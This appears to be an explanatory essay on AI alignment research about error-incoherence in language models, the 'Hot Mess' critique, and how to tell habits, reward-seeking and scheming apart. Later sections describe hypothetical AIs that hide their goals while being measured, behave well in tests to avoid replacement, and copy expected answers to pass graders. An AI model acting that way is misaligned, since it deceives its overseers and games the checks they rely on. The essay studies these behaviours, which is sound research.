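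For a program that either passes or fails a single test, error-incoherence equals the share of attempts that pass. If a model passes 80 percent of the time, its error is 0.2, its squared bias is 0.2² = 0.04 and its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so its error-incoherence is 0.16 / 0.2 = 0.8. A model that never passes scores 0, because it always fails in the same way.

Hägele and colleagues tested models current in the summer of 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about safety. Errors were more inconsistent on tasks where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. These tasks were also harder, so the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same task. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were considerably more inconsistent.

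The results for model size were mixed. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that descends step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests they learned the correct target before they learned to reach it reliably. In their summary, Hägele and colleagues call the effect of longer reasoning their most robust finding and the relationship with intelligence "inconsistent".

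Averaging several answers reduces the variance without changing the bias. With a squared bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.06, averaging six independent answers lowers the variance to 0.01 and error-incoherence to one third. Averaging is easy for exam questions but often impossible for an agent that sends emails or deletes files, because the agent can't undo its first attempt.

These results seem to conflict with Ajayi and colleagues' finding that reasoning made choices more consistent, but the two studies varied reasoning in different ways. Ajayi and colleagues switched it on and off, while Hägele and colleagues mostly compared cases in which a model happened to reason for longer or shorter. When Hägele and colleagues deliberately allowed more reasoning, errors became slightly more consistent for every model except Sonnet 4. Being able to reason can therefore make a model more consistent,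 but an unusually long chain of reasoning may be a sign that the model is struggling.

### What inconsistent errors say about goals

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that this measure has little to do with whether an AI pursues a goal. A rock counts as perfectly coherent, as does a broken model that gives the same wrong answer to every question. A model that almost never makes a mistake counts as highly incoherent if its variance, though small, is far larger than its bias. The critique also disputes the "Hot Mess" paper's emphasis on larger models being less coherent. In the Gemma 3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on four of five groups of questions.

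Variation in behaviour can also serve a fixed goal. As one commenter pointed out, the best strategy in some games is to choose at random. A perfect rock-paper-scissors player chooses unpredictably because she wants to win.

One of the paper's researchers accepted part of this criticism, saying that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name and agreeing that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment.

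Another commenter defended the link between an AI's errors and its goals, arguing that a very capable AI with the wrong goal would usually know which action served that goal best and take it every time. Its errors should therefore resemble one another, so varied errors are some evidence against such a goal. The critic replied that a deceptive AI could look inconsistent but friendly while researchers were measuring it. The defence is reasonable for an AI that openly pursues its goal in the task being tested, but not for one that has a reason to hide its goal or whose goal has no bearing on the science question it is answering.

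The experiments by Hägele and colleagues therefore support the claim that models are unreliable on long tasks, where their errors tend to differ from one attempt to the next, at least in models of that generation. They do not show whether a more capable model that completes long tasks would have a stable objective.

### Which model for which purpose?

A utility function fitted to a familiar task, with allowance for random error, is the best starting point for predicting a model's choices in that task. There is strong evidence that these functions differ between tasks, so one fitted to a particular task needs to be checked before it is used in another. A single function is more useful for comparing a model's broad priorities, because the order of categories changed little between tasks. It is a poor basis for claims about exchange rates, such as how many lives a model would give up for something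 else.

An engineer planning for accidents in long tasks should expect errors that vary, and check the work at several points instead of looking for one recurring mistake. For someone planning safeguards for very capable AI, it makes sense to prepare for fitness-seeking and scheming without treating either as established. There is less direct evidence for them than for inconsistent errors, but safeguards that assume only habits and accidents could fail badly if an AI has learned to hide what it wants. Coherence arguments give some reason to expect pressure towards consistency, but not to expect a particular goal.

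To test for a stable utility function, researchers could fit one to the choices a model makes while writing news articles, then use it, without refitting, to predict the model's choices while writing school essays. The function should predict these choices better than a separate ranking for each task, several hidden rankings, or a simple habit such as choosing the first option.

Developers could distinguish a habit from an aim by changing what an action leads to, as the experimenters did when they made sugar pellets unpleasant for rats. Suppose a model has learned to copy expected answers into its programs, and the developers tell it, credibly, that the grader now penalises this. A reward-seeker should stop at once, while a model with a habit may carry on until further training weakens the habit. A model whose aim is working programs should not have been copying answers at all, unless its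 instructions told it to. Repeating the test many times would show whether a model responds consistently, and comparing its actions with their results would show whether it was reaching the same end by different means.

An influence-seeker is harder to tell from a schemer, because both have a reason to behave well in any test that could get them replaced. Redwood Research expects an influence-seeker to care about the period over which developers select models, and a schemer to care about the much longer term. Behaviour alone cannot distinguish an agent's goals from its errors even when the agent is honest, so researchers would need evidence about the computations inside the model, or about which motives its training could have reinforced.
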